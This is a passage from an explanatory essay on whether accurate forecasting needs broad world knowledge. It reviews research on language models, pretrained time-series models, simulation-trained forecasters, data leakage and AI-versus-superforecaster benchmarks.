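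To isolate the effect of size, Merrill and colleagues compared two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On simulated epidemics, both greater size and the extra training made long-range forecasts worse. At 210 days, the extra training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. The larger assistant's average error was about 4 × 10⁵⁴ cases a day, in populations of at most a million. An SIR model can't make an error this large because the number of susceptible people limits the cases it can predict.

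The measles result is less certain than the simulated one. Leaving out the three Mistral models, which forecast well for their modest capability, weakens the 16-week correlation to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. The models' forecasts were mostly too low. The actual count should fall below a model's 90th-percentile forecast 90% of the time, but at 16 weeks it did so only 21% of the time. More capable models came closer to 90% and had better Brier scores at every threshold tested. Their worse CRPS probably comes largely from a minority of enormous overshoots, since a few models had average scores above 100,000 while the Mistral models' were around 400. A human planner would immediately reject many of those forecasts, but an automatic ordering system might not.

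### Knowing more and forecasting better

These results show that a more capable general model does not always forecast better. They are much weaker evidence against the value of information, because in the main tests the models weren't told what the numbers measured. Adding one sentence to say that a series showed a communicable disease changed the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date of COVID-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though the models may have memorized how the pandemic went, as with Enron.

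Knowledge improves a forecast only if the model uses it. Naming the domain made no difference to forecasts of prices during hyperinflation, even though models correctly identified the crisis in answer to 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

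This study doesn't refute the strong claim, because a broad model's bad forecast doesn't show that a narrow model can make a good one. Mantis is better evidence that a narrow model can. The study doesn't refute the marginal claim either, since it mostly compared models given the same numbers and nothing else.

The practical claim needs qualification, because results depend heavily on how a developer uses a general model. Merrill and colleagues asked models for forecasts directly, mostly at the lowest reasoning setting. When they retested three models with more reasoning, the long-range measles forecasts changed very little. Aygün and colleagues instead had language models write programs to forecast influenza, and newer models generally wrote better ones. The best program's error score fell from 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general model may therefore be an inexpensive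 way to produce a narrow forecaster. An assessor could read the program line by line and run it without the language model that wrote it.

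## Forecasting models pretrained on many fields

Mantis handles one field, but the larger pretrained time-series models forecast sales, road traffic, electricity load and hospital visits with a single set of weights. Most of the evidence suggests that these models carry familiarity with the shapes of number series from field to field, such as weekly cycles, slow growth and jumps that fade. It gives less support to the idea that they carry facts, for example that cold weather raises both gas use and hospital admissions. Their range therefore may not show that accurate forecasters end up modelling nearly everything.

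### From a list of numbers to a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3, one of the most accurate of these models, on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion values. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how it works.

The model first rescales each series. In the simplest version of this step, it subtracts the average of the history from every value and divides by the standard deviation. A shop's sales of 90, 100 and 110 jars and a power station's output of 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000 megawatt-hours then both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and nothing in the scaled values shows whether they came from jars or megawatt-hours. TimesFM-3 also removes strong trends, and it reverses both steps at the end.

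The model then cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into a vector, much as a language model does with a piece of a word. Two years of daily sales become 23 patches. The model compares patches with one another, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches, so using patches instead of single values reduces the comparisons about a thousandfold.

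That core is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Each layer updates a patch's vector with a weighted mixture of earlier patches, and it computes the weights from the patches themselves. The weeks before this Christmas can therefore draw heavily on the weeks before last Christmas. Some models use a recurrent core instead, which reads the series in order and keeps a running summary H:

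H(now) = A × H(one step ago) + B

During training, the network learns how the newest value determines A and B. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) chose a recurrent core for economic data partly because they think patches can blur the timing of a turning point.

For each future step, TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles, from the 10% quantile, which the outcome should fall below 10% of the time, to the 90% quantile. A network can learn to do this by minimizing the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. If the forecast is 120 jars, the loss is 9 for sales of 130 and 1 for sales of 110. The average loss is lowest when sales exceed the forecast one time in ten.

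These outputs stop at the 90th percentile, so a retailer who wants enough stock for 99 weeks in 100 needs another method. TimesFM-3's single best guess is the median, which is zero for a product that sells in only three weeks out of ten. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations of such products, ordering by the median would have left shelves persistently empty. Averaging the nine quantiles fixed the problem, but did no better than averaging past sales.

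### Covariates without facts

In recent models, some layers also compare the target with other series, including covariates such as prices. A retailer can supply two years of sales and prices, along with next quarter's planned prices. According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), the newest models infer from the supplied history how the covariates affect the target, without further training. The two years of history show how sales changed after price cuts, so the models don't need a stored fact about price cuts.

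*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chronos-2's training on covariates relied entirely on artificial data. The model learned to use variables such as prices and temperatures in its forecasts without training on real examples of their effects.

Covariates can improve forecasts. *$t_0$* (2026) measures skill, the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last cycle. Giving its model covariates with known future values, such as a holiday calendar, raised skill by 6.3 points on the tasks that had them. Covariates known only for the past added 2.7 points. These gains give some support to the marginal claim, but people chose the wider knowledge and supplied it to the model as a column of numbers. Covariates can also make forecasts worse. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as a covariate in simulations with a yearly cycle,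 its error rose in seven of eight settings.

The leading models are close in accuracy. In October, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compared TimesFM-3 with models including Chronos-2 and Datadog's Toto 2.0. TimesFM-3 came first in at least five of eight categories on every set of tests, but on short-range tasks its error was within about 6% of Toto 2.0's in every category.

### Guessing the process

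What do the weights contain, if the history supplies the facts? Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, describe their model as an approximation to Bayesian inference. Training acquaints the network with many kinds of process that could generate a series. Given a new history, it weighs up which of them are plausible and averages their forecasts:

P(future | history) = sum over processes of P(future | history, process) × P(process | history)

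Suppose sales of a product suddenly double. In the training series, 80% of such jumps were brief spikes and 20% were lasting shifts. The forecast should therefore lean towards a return to normal. Now suppose sales are still high a week later, which happens after 10% of spikes and 90% of shifts. The probability of a lasting shift becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

and the forecast should move most of the way to the new level. None of this requires knowing what the product is or why people bought it. The network never writes out such a calculation, but training rewards it for producing similar answers.

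If that is roughly what these models do, they could be trained entirely on synthetic series that jump, drift and repeat in about the right proportions.

### A billion series from a formula

In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on about a billion simulated series and no real data, then tested them on real series.

Their simulator is built on the seasonal ARIMA model, which adds repeating cycles to the ARIMA models that economists were using by the 1970s. In the simplest case, each value is the previous one times a fixed number, plus a random shock. If that number is 0.9, a shock's effect halves in about seven steps. If it is 1.1, the effect is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, which makes the series useless for training.

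With several past values in the equation, nobody can see at a glance whether a set of coefficients will explode. Oreshkin and colleagues therefore start from the equation's poles, which are numbers that determine how shocks fade or grow. The series is stable if every pole has a size below 1. Poles of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, give

value = 1.4 × (previous value) − 0.45 × (value before that) + shock

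which is stable even though 1.4 looks alarming. The simulator works as follows:

1. It picks at random how many past values and shocks the equation uses, and whether those past values are the most recent ones or lie whole cycles back, such as 7 or 14 days.
2. It draws the poles, converts them into coefficients and runs the equation on random shocks.
3. It takes running totals of the result, which produces trends and seasonal patterns that drift.
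4. To get two cycles at once, it combines a fast series with a slow one, by adding them or by letting the slow one stretch and shrink the fast one. Real road traffic looks like this, with daily peaks that are lower at weekends.
5. It adds noise that grows with the level of the series, including spikes and bursts.

The tests used two collections. GIFT-Eval contains 23 datasets from seven fields, including solar power, Seattle traffic, restaurant visits, car parts, births and COVID-19 deaths. The M-series collection has over 100,000 series, mostly about business and economics, from three of the M competitions that preceded M5 and from a tourism contest. The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better for both. CRPS scores the whole forecast distribution. MASE is the forecast's average error divided by the average error, measured on the past data, of repeating the last cycle. On GIFT-Eval,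 both measures are scaled so that repeating the last cycle scores 1.

| Forecaster | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | M-series CRPS | M-series MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, simulated series only | 0.573 | 0.837 | 0.097 | 0.877 |
| N-BEATS, simulated series only | 0.602 | 0.849 | 0.096 | 0.869 |
| Chronos-Small, simulated series only | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.100 | 0.896 |
| Chronos-Small as released, mostly real data | 0.662 | 0.892 | 0.103 | 0.882 |
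| Moirai-Large as released | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.128 | 1.027 |
| TimesFM (first version) as released | 0.680 | 1.077 | 0.098 | 0.930 |
| PatchTST, trained on each test dataset's own past | 0.587 | 0.848 | 0.090 | 1.613 |
| AutoARIMA, fitted to each series | 0.912 | 1.074 | 0.096 | 0.843 |

PatchTST is a standard forecasting network. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, a PatchTST trained on simulations beat every model in the comparison that had learned from real data. It also beat the same network trained on earlier data from the test datasets. If the accuracy of these models depended much on facts about traffic or restaurants, the one trained on simulations should not have beaten the others.

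The best network's CRPS was 37% lower than AutoARIMA's, which is also odd because AutoARIMA searches for the ARIMA equation that best fits each series, and the networks were trained on the output of such equations. The simulator's later steps produce patterns that a single ARIMA equation can't, but N-BEATS still beat AutoARIMA when it was trained on plain seasonal ARIMA series.

The method was not always the most accurate; AutoARIMA had the lowest MASE on the M-series, which are shorter and more regular. When Oreshkin and colleagues looked for real monthly series that their simulator covered poorly, they mostly found abrupt shifts in level and isolated spikes or outages, the kinds of changes that outside events cause. The simulator has no covariates. The pretrained models it was compared with date from 2024, and newer ones are better.

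### How much the simulator matters

TempoPFN gets closer to those newer models. Moroshan and colleagues trained this recurrent network, which has about 40 million parameters, on series from ten kinds of generator, some borrowed from sound-synthesis software. Its CRPS on GIFT-Eval was 0.533, ahead of TimesFM 2.0 at 0.550 and the faster Chronos-Bolt at 0.574. It did well on bursty series such as server loads and COVID-19 deaths, but badly on some long-range forecasts with several overlapping cycles. On one electricity dataset, its error was about 54% higher than TiRex's, a model trained partly on real data.

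Changing the simulator affected accuracy far more than changing the network did. When Moroshan and colleagues trained a small version of Chronos-2 on the same artificial series, its CRPS differed from TempoPFN's by 0.7%. When they left out one generator, which produces noisy series that keep returning to a moving average, CRPS rose by 26%.

On fev-bench, a newer set of 100 tasks, TempoPFN came fifth. It reduced error by 26% compared with a forecast that repeats the last cycle, while Chronos-2 reduced it by 36%. TempoPFN cannot use covariates or related series, which probably explains part of the gap. Chronos-2's training on real data may explain some of the rest, although a version trained only on artificial series remains highly competitive.

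Earlier researchers were less successful with simulation. According to Oreshkin and colleagues, the developers of the original Chronos found that training on artificial data alone could make forecasts significantly worse, and a 2024 study found that even a small amount of real data was more useful. In 2026, Sprangers and colleagues at the forecasting company Nixtla also got weak results when they tested the company's own simulator. Their networks were tiny, with under 200,000 parameters, and classical methods had the lowest error in nine of ten settings.

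The network trained on simulations did worst on hourly data, where its error was 2.4 to 5.4 times that of repeating the previous day. Real hourly series have a strong daily cycle, which scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, while the typical score in the simulated series was 0.03. Adding daily and weekly cycles to the simulations cut the error by 43% to 63%, though repeating the previous day still did better. So a simulator does need some knowledge of the world, including that people sleep at night, but adding these cycles takes a few lines of code.

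### Where small models keep up

If pretraining mainly supplies good first guesses about shapes, it should help most when a series is short and less as its history grows. Sprangers and colleagues found this pattern. With a few dozen observations, a network trained on simulations had up to 34% less error than the same network trained on the target series, but with several hundred, the network trained on the target series was usually better.

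Ebrahim and colleagues saw the same pattern in TimesFM-3. They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so the series could not have been in the model's training data. One process was a seasonal ARIMA with a yearly cycle. With two years of monthly data, AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal equation, and TimesFM-3 had 42% less error than AutoARIMA. With four years or more, AutoARIMA had 21% to 24% less error. Repeating last year's figures beat TimesFM-3 at every series length.

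TimesFM-3 was the safest choice. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in any setting, while every classical method had at least one setting where its error was 2.2 times the best or more. A company that forecasts thousands of unfamiliar series might reasonably value that consistency. But it held only for forecasts up to about 24 monthly steps ahead. On series that had grown and then levelled off at about 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps, and the two other pretrained models in that test also predicted a decline. Nobody has established why. If the series had been the number of homes with electricity in a village of 200 homes, a person who knew that would not have predicted a decline.

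Results on real data are similar. Ebrahim and colleagues tested pretrained models, including TimesFM-3, on a sample of 1,000 monthly series from the 2018 M4 competition. The four best competition entries, which were built specifically for the M4 series, were still slightly more accurate than every pretrained model they tried.

In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 49,500 parameters on two years of one home's daily electricity use. Its average error was 4.28. A version of TimesFM with 500 million parameters had an error of 4.49 after extra training on the same data. This comparison covers only one household, which limits its use as evidence against large models. The same study also reports an error of 3.78 for TiRex, a pretrained model, with no extra training and at the same history length and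 horizon. If those tests are comparable, TiRex was the most accurate of the three.

A pretrained model saves a lot of work and forecasts well from short histories, but these findings show that the older approach remains competitive when a company has long records and is willing to build a model for them.

### Economic indicators

Economic series are a harder test of transfer because they make up only a small share of most training collections and policy decisions can change their course. Ebrahim and colleagues had several models forecast 101 American monthly indicators from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data end. AutoARIMA had the lowest average error (MASE), at 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The difference was not statistically significant, and a few series caused much of it. For example, short-term interest rates had fallen in 2024,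 and TimesFM-3 extended the fall much too far. A forecaster that could read the central bank's statements might have avoided this error.

Other researchers report better results. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) reports that pretrained models could match or beat classical ones. The pretrained models got worse during rapid shocks but recovered faster than the classical ones. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which Chronos-2 beat a standard economic model on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. Training Chronos-2 further on economic data made most of its forecasts worse.

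Carriero and colleagues' own model, MACROCAST, has only a million parameters. They trained it on simulated series, then for nine minutes on series simulated from economic models fitted to the figures available at the time. It never trained directly on real unemployment figures. It beat a simple autoregression in about 80% of comparisons, and it matched or surpassed Chronos-2, which has 120 times as many parameters. The specialised training helped it better capture how economic series typically move together over time.

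### Leaks between training and test data

Any model trained on real data may score better than it should, because it may have trained on the test data. In *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets used for 22 pretrained models. They found no case of developers mistakenly testing a model on its own training data. But one team's training data was often another team's test data, and only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models.

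Overlaps between training and test data are hard to spot. One popular training collection contains solar output for every American state at five-minute intervals. GIFT-Eval includes Alabama's solar output at ten-minute intervals, taken from a different archive, so a search for identical files would miss the overlap.

Revisions to economic data create a further problem. Statistical agencies revise their first estimates of American economic growth by an average of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. Training a model on today's version of the 2015 figures therefore gives it information that no forecaster had in 2015. Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to avoid this problem.

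The leak that matters most for the question of world knowledge is indirect, through other series that cover the same period. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on cash withdrawals, tourism and seven stock indices, once with index data ending in December 2019 and once with index data running to December 2020. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020, although neither had trained on that index. Up to 1 May, the version whose training included the crash in other indices had about 12% less error on average over ten repetitions, and it did better in eight of them. After that date, the two were about equal.

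So a network can learn something about an event from numbers alone, but the experiment doesn't show exactly what it learned. The network may have stored the crash of 2020, or it may only have learned that share prices can fall that fast, which it could have learned from the 2008 crash. The training indices also included the Dow Jones, which moves almost in step with the S&P 500.

Simulated training data rules out both kinds of leak, although developers can still adjust a simulator until models trained on its data do well on a familiar benchmark. Simulated data is popular partly because of this protection. *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (Biswas and El Karoui, 2026) adds that public time series are scarce compared with text, and reports that artificial data is now a core component of the leading models.

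### Forecasting with models built for words, sounds and pictures

*Zero Shot Time Series Forecasting* compared four pretrained time-series models with GPT, the speech-recognition model Whisper and the image model ViT. It used simple adapters to convert the series into a form each model could accept, without retraining any model. A time-series model was best on most of the nine datasets. If general knowledge were what made a good numerical forecaster, GPT should have beaten the time-series models, which had only ever processed numbers.

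GPT was surprisingly competitive and sometimes won. That could be because it recognised what a series measured, or because it learned to continue repetition, growth and interruption in text and could do the same with digits. The comparison does not show which explanation is right. Results for language models also go out of date quickly, and most forecasters who use one give it the question in words along with news to read, which this test did not do.

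### Broad data and broad knowledge

A model trained only on simulations contains no facts about any particular shop, city or disease. Everything in it came from the simulator, whose code an assessor can read. Such models forecast traffic, sales and births about as well as many models trained on real data, so success in many fields is poor evidence that a model contains knowledge about those fields.

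A model trained on real data may still contain something more. TimesFM-3 learned partly from counts of Wikipedia page views and Google searches, which rise and fall with elections, deaths and epidemics. Some of those events may have left traces in its weights, as the 2020 crash perhaps did in Meyer and colleagues' experiment. But TimesFM-3 forecasts from the numbers alone, without the names of the articles or search terms. A stored curve might help it continue a similar one, but it is hard to see how anyone could use that curve to find out who won an election.

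A larger limitation of the benchmarks is that almost every competitor on GIFT-Eval works from numbers alone. First place there shows that a model makes good use of a series' past, but a forecaster who had also read about the roadworks or the new restaurant across the street might have done better. The standard set at the start was the best result anyone gets by any means, so these results weaken the strong claim without refuting it.

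So training the retailer's forecaster on a trillion values from dozens of fields is not in itself a reason to doubt that its knowledge is narrow, though training it on text would be.

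## Language models as forecasters

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text. Its ability to estimate the probability of an election result or a strike is largely a by-product of that training. A language-model forecaster therefore starts with the broad knowledge that, according to the strong claim, any accurate forecaster must end up with. These systems are good evidence of how much broad knowledge helps forecasting.

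### Why text is a special case

Nearly everything people write about affects the text they produce. A model predicts the next move in a chess report better if it has learned the rules of chess, and the end of a court judgment better if it has learned some law. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing may need more ability than the writers had.

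Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what follows. Scientific papers pose the same problem. The researchers only had to write down their result, while the model has to predict it from the methods section.

A perfect predictor of text would therefore need a model of most of the world, which is close to what the strong claim requires. But text is hardly one field, since its causes include every field that people write about, so the argument doesn't carry over to a single field such as cough syrup. The argument also concerns what training rewards, and a model may learn far less than that. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, and a model reduces its average error much more by learning grammar and common facts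 than by learning rare facts.

### From a question to a probability

A language model by itself has no information about events after its training data end, and it can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs. Developers deal with both problems by running the model inside a larger program. Designs vary, but the usual steps are these:

1. The model breaks the question into smaller ones. For "Will the central bank cut rates in March?", these might include how often the bank has cut in similar conditions and what its members have said lately.
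2. It searches the news, reads the results and uses them to choose the next search.
3. Several copies of the model do this independently, and each gives a probability.
4. The program combines these probabilities into one.
5. It corrects the result for the model's known biases.

Murphy (2026) recorded the search step in detail in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. His system takes up to ten steps, and after each one the model writes down a probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. One test question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed.

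In one run, the model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model found that Google Maps had changed its label, and stayed there for seven more steps. While preparing its final answer, the model combined two facts it had already found, that WorldAtlas used fixed map images and that somebody would have to redraw them by hand, and cut the forecast to 28%. The new name did not appear in time.

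The other four runs missed this point, and the average of all five was 57%. Averaging still helps, for a purely arithmetical reason:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the runs − variance of the runs

The five forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20, so their variance was 0.04. The average forecast scored 0.32, while the individual runs scored about 0.36 on average. An average forecast can never score worse than the mean score of the individual forecasts, but it can score much worse than the best one, which here scored 0.08.

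Developers have tried to improve on the plain average. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. When a language model read all the forecasts and chose a final number, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. A supervisor model that looks for disagreements between the runs and searches further to settle them gave better results. Murphy tried a similar method on his own questions and found the plain average more accurate.

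The last step is necessary because language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model that says 60% when 85% would be right. A common correction, Platt scaling, works on the odds:

new odds = c × (old odds)ᵃ

The developer estimates a and c from past forecasts. With a = 2 and c = 1, the correction squares the odds, so a forecast of 70%, or 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or 84%. If 70% was already right, the correction worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23, so its value depends on the quality of the past forecasts used to estimate a and c. Murphy found no clear overall gain from the correction with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

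Murphy also tested whether the model's informal updating made its forecasts worse. In one version, the model only rated how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a program then applied Bayes' rule. He measured accuracy with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always saying 50%. The version that used Bayes' rule scored 65.7 at best, and the informal version scored 70.4. News stories repeat one another, so it is hard to keep a formula from counting the same evidence several times.

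### Results against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with them on yes-or-no questions, and adds 500 new questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The paper projected that models would catch up around November 2026.

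Parity came sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were truly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the evidence for their parity is weaker.

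Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
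| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave 70% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 69.8%. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranked people and bots together. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

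In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus competition open to everyone. De Neufville, who is a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

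Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and no current system answered the same questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for difficulty. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams beat individuals. The institute that runs ForecastBench also warns that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

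The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems. Professionals and bots answer the same new questions, and in the spring tournament the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The questions are short-term, though, so the near-parity between bots and professionals may not extend to forecasts several years ahead.

Some sceptics expected progress to stop at parity with human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think human performance is already close to the limit set by irreducible error. The 2026 results do not yet contradict this. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, even a much better model of the world would improve such forecasts only a little.

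### Data series and one-off events

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series. For example, one question was whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many concern one-off events, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions first, in May 2026. A preliminary list for those questions had 17 entries above the superforecasters by July.

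Murphy found a similar difference when he compared AI systems with a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule repeats the market price for market questions, which concern one-off events, and gives the historical frequency for each type of data question. It had a Brier Index of 81.5 on market questions and 58.3 on data questions. Murphy's system beat it by a clearly significant 4.5 points on data questions. The system's 2.3-point gain on market questions could easily be luck, with only 200 questions. Grok 4.20 scored 4.7 points above the rule on data questions and 1.9 points below it on market questions.

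The language model's clearest advantage was on the questions that seem to require the least understanding of people. Historical frequency is a weak baseline for these questions because it ignores a series' current value and recent movement. Murphy's system could download the series and take both into account. Murphy didn't test a pretrained time-series model, which might have improved on the baseline as much without using any text.

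### What the market price supplies

For market questions, ForecastBench's main competition shows each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that some models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

Dominus calculated how much seeing the market price helps a model forecast. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. These models cannot search the web.

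| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price or search, these models did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. When given the price, they did worse than if they had copied it. Copying the price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

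Dominus then tested 527 forecasters against the more recent price on the day forecasts were due, and 442 were significantly less accurate. With that many tests, a few forecasters will look good by luck, and after a correction for this, none clearly beat the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each passes a significance test without the correction, which is a reasonable standard for them because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. The superforecasters had seen the price, and some discussed it in their written reasons.

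A Financial Times comparison, as Good Judgment summarises it, points to the same conclusion. An AI system matched the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. Its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Language models can do more than copy, however. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system on 1,610 questions from active prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. The system must therefore have used information that was not reflected in the price, which modestly supports the marginal claim.

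### Research, judgement and general capability

Search matters a great deal to a language model's forecasts, evidently because what the model remembers from training is a poor substitute for recent news. When Bridgewater's researchers removed search in a live test on open markets, the system's Brier score rose to about 3.6 times its former level, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) separated skill at finding information from skill at using it. They collected 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and saved about 10,000 web pages for each, so that models could search without finding the outcome. The questions covered court cases, elections, storms, rocket launches and many other subjects. Each model forecast once after doing its own research and once from a fixed summary of someone else's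 research. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus came first when it did its own research but fell behind Gemini when both had the same material, so its lead came from finding better evidence. De Neufville, who now works with the forecasting company Preseen, has come to a similar view. He used to think hard-to-quantify judgement was central to forecasting, but now believes people often rely on it because proper research would take too long. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

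Accuracy also improves with general capability. When Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the research and instructions the same, the Brier score fell from 0.138 to 0.129. On ForecastBench, GPT-4 scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later, scored 0.101. An exception is the runaway epidemic forecasts that Merrill and colleagues found in more capable models, which were given only numbers and no search.

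Some of the remaining errors come from a poor understanding of people. In October 2025 Nigeria's university lecturers began a two-week warning strike, and their union's president said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". Opus estimated a 72% chance of another nationwide strike of at least a week by the end of the year. A more accurate system, built by Liptay and colleagues, estimated 30%. It gave weight to progress on five of the union's seven demands and to the union's habit of allowing the government several weeks after a warning strike. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed a deal in December.

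Opus had treated a bargaining position as a plan. Someone who had followed labour disputes in other countries or trades might have avoided this mistake, so wider knowledge could have improved a forecast in one field. Such cases were a minority even among Opus's worst forecasts. Experts reviewed 130 of these and found serious reasoning errors in only 24.

### Smaller models trained to forecast

A developer can also train a model specifically to forecast. The usual method uses questions whose outcomes are now known but were not in the model's original training data. The model reasons about each question and gives a probability, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to good scores.

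The start-up Mantic did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's score on past Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where higher is better, about level with the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro. Foresight-32B, a smaller model from Lightning Rod, did less well in Murphy's comparison. Its overall Brier Index was 69.3, while Murphy's system scored 74.9 and the rule without a language model scored 70.8 on the same questions.

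Only the last stage of these models' training was specific to forecasting. Both developers started from a general language model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. Nobody seems to have got comparable results on questions about world events from a model without that general training. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a company that spends longer than that building a specialised system may find that the next general model forecasts just as well.

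### Adding text to a numerical series

News can also improve a numerical forecast. Alur and colleagues give the example of a company estimating a property's value next year from the prices of similar properties. A report that the foundations of a nearby building are shifting should lower the estimate, but the company's statistical model has no variable for this information.

*Context is Key*, by Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), tests whether models can use information of this kind. Each task pairs a numerical history with a text that a good forecast has to take into account. In one, the history shows a city's electricity use, and the text describes a heatwave that will multiply consumption for a few hours. The most accurate method was to give a large language model both the numbers and the text and have it write out the forecast. This method beat forecasting models built for numerical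 series, though it sometimes made very large errors.

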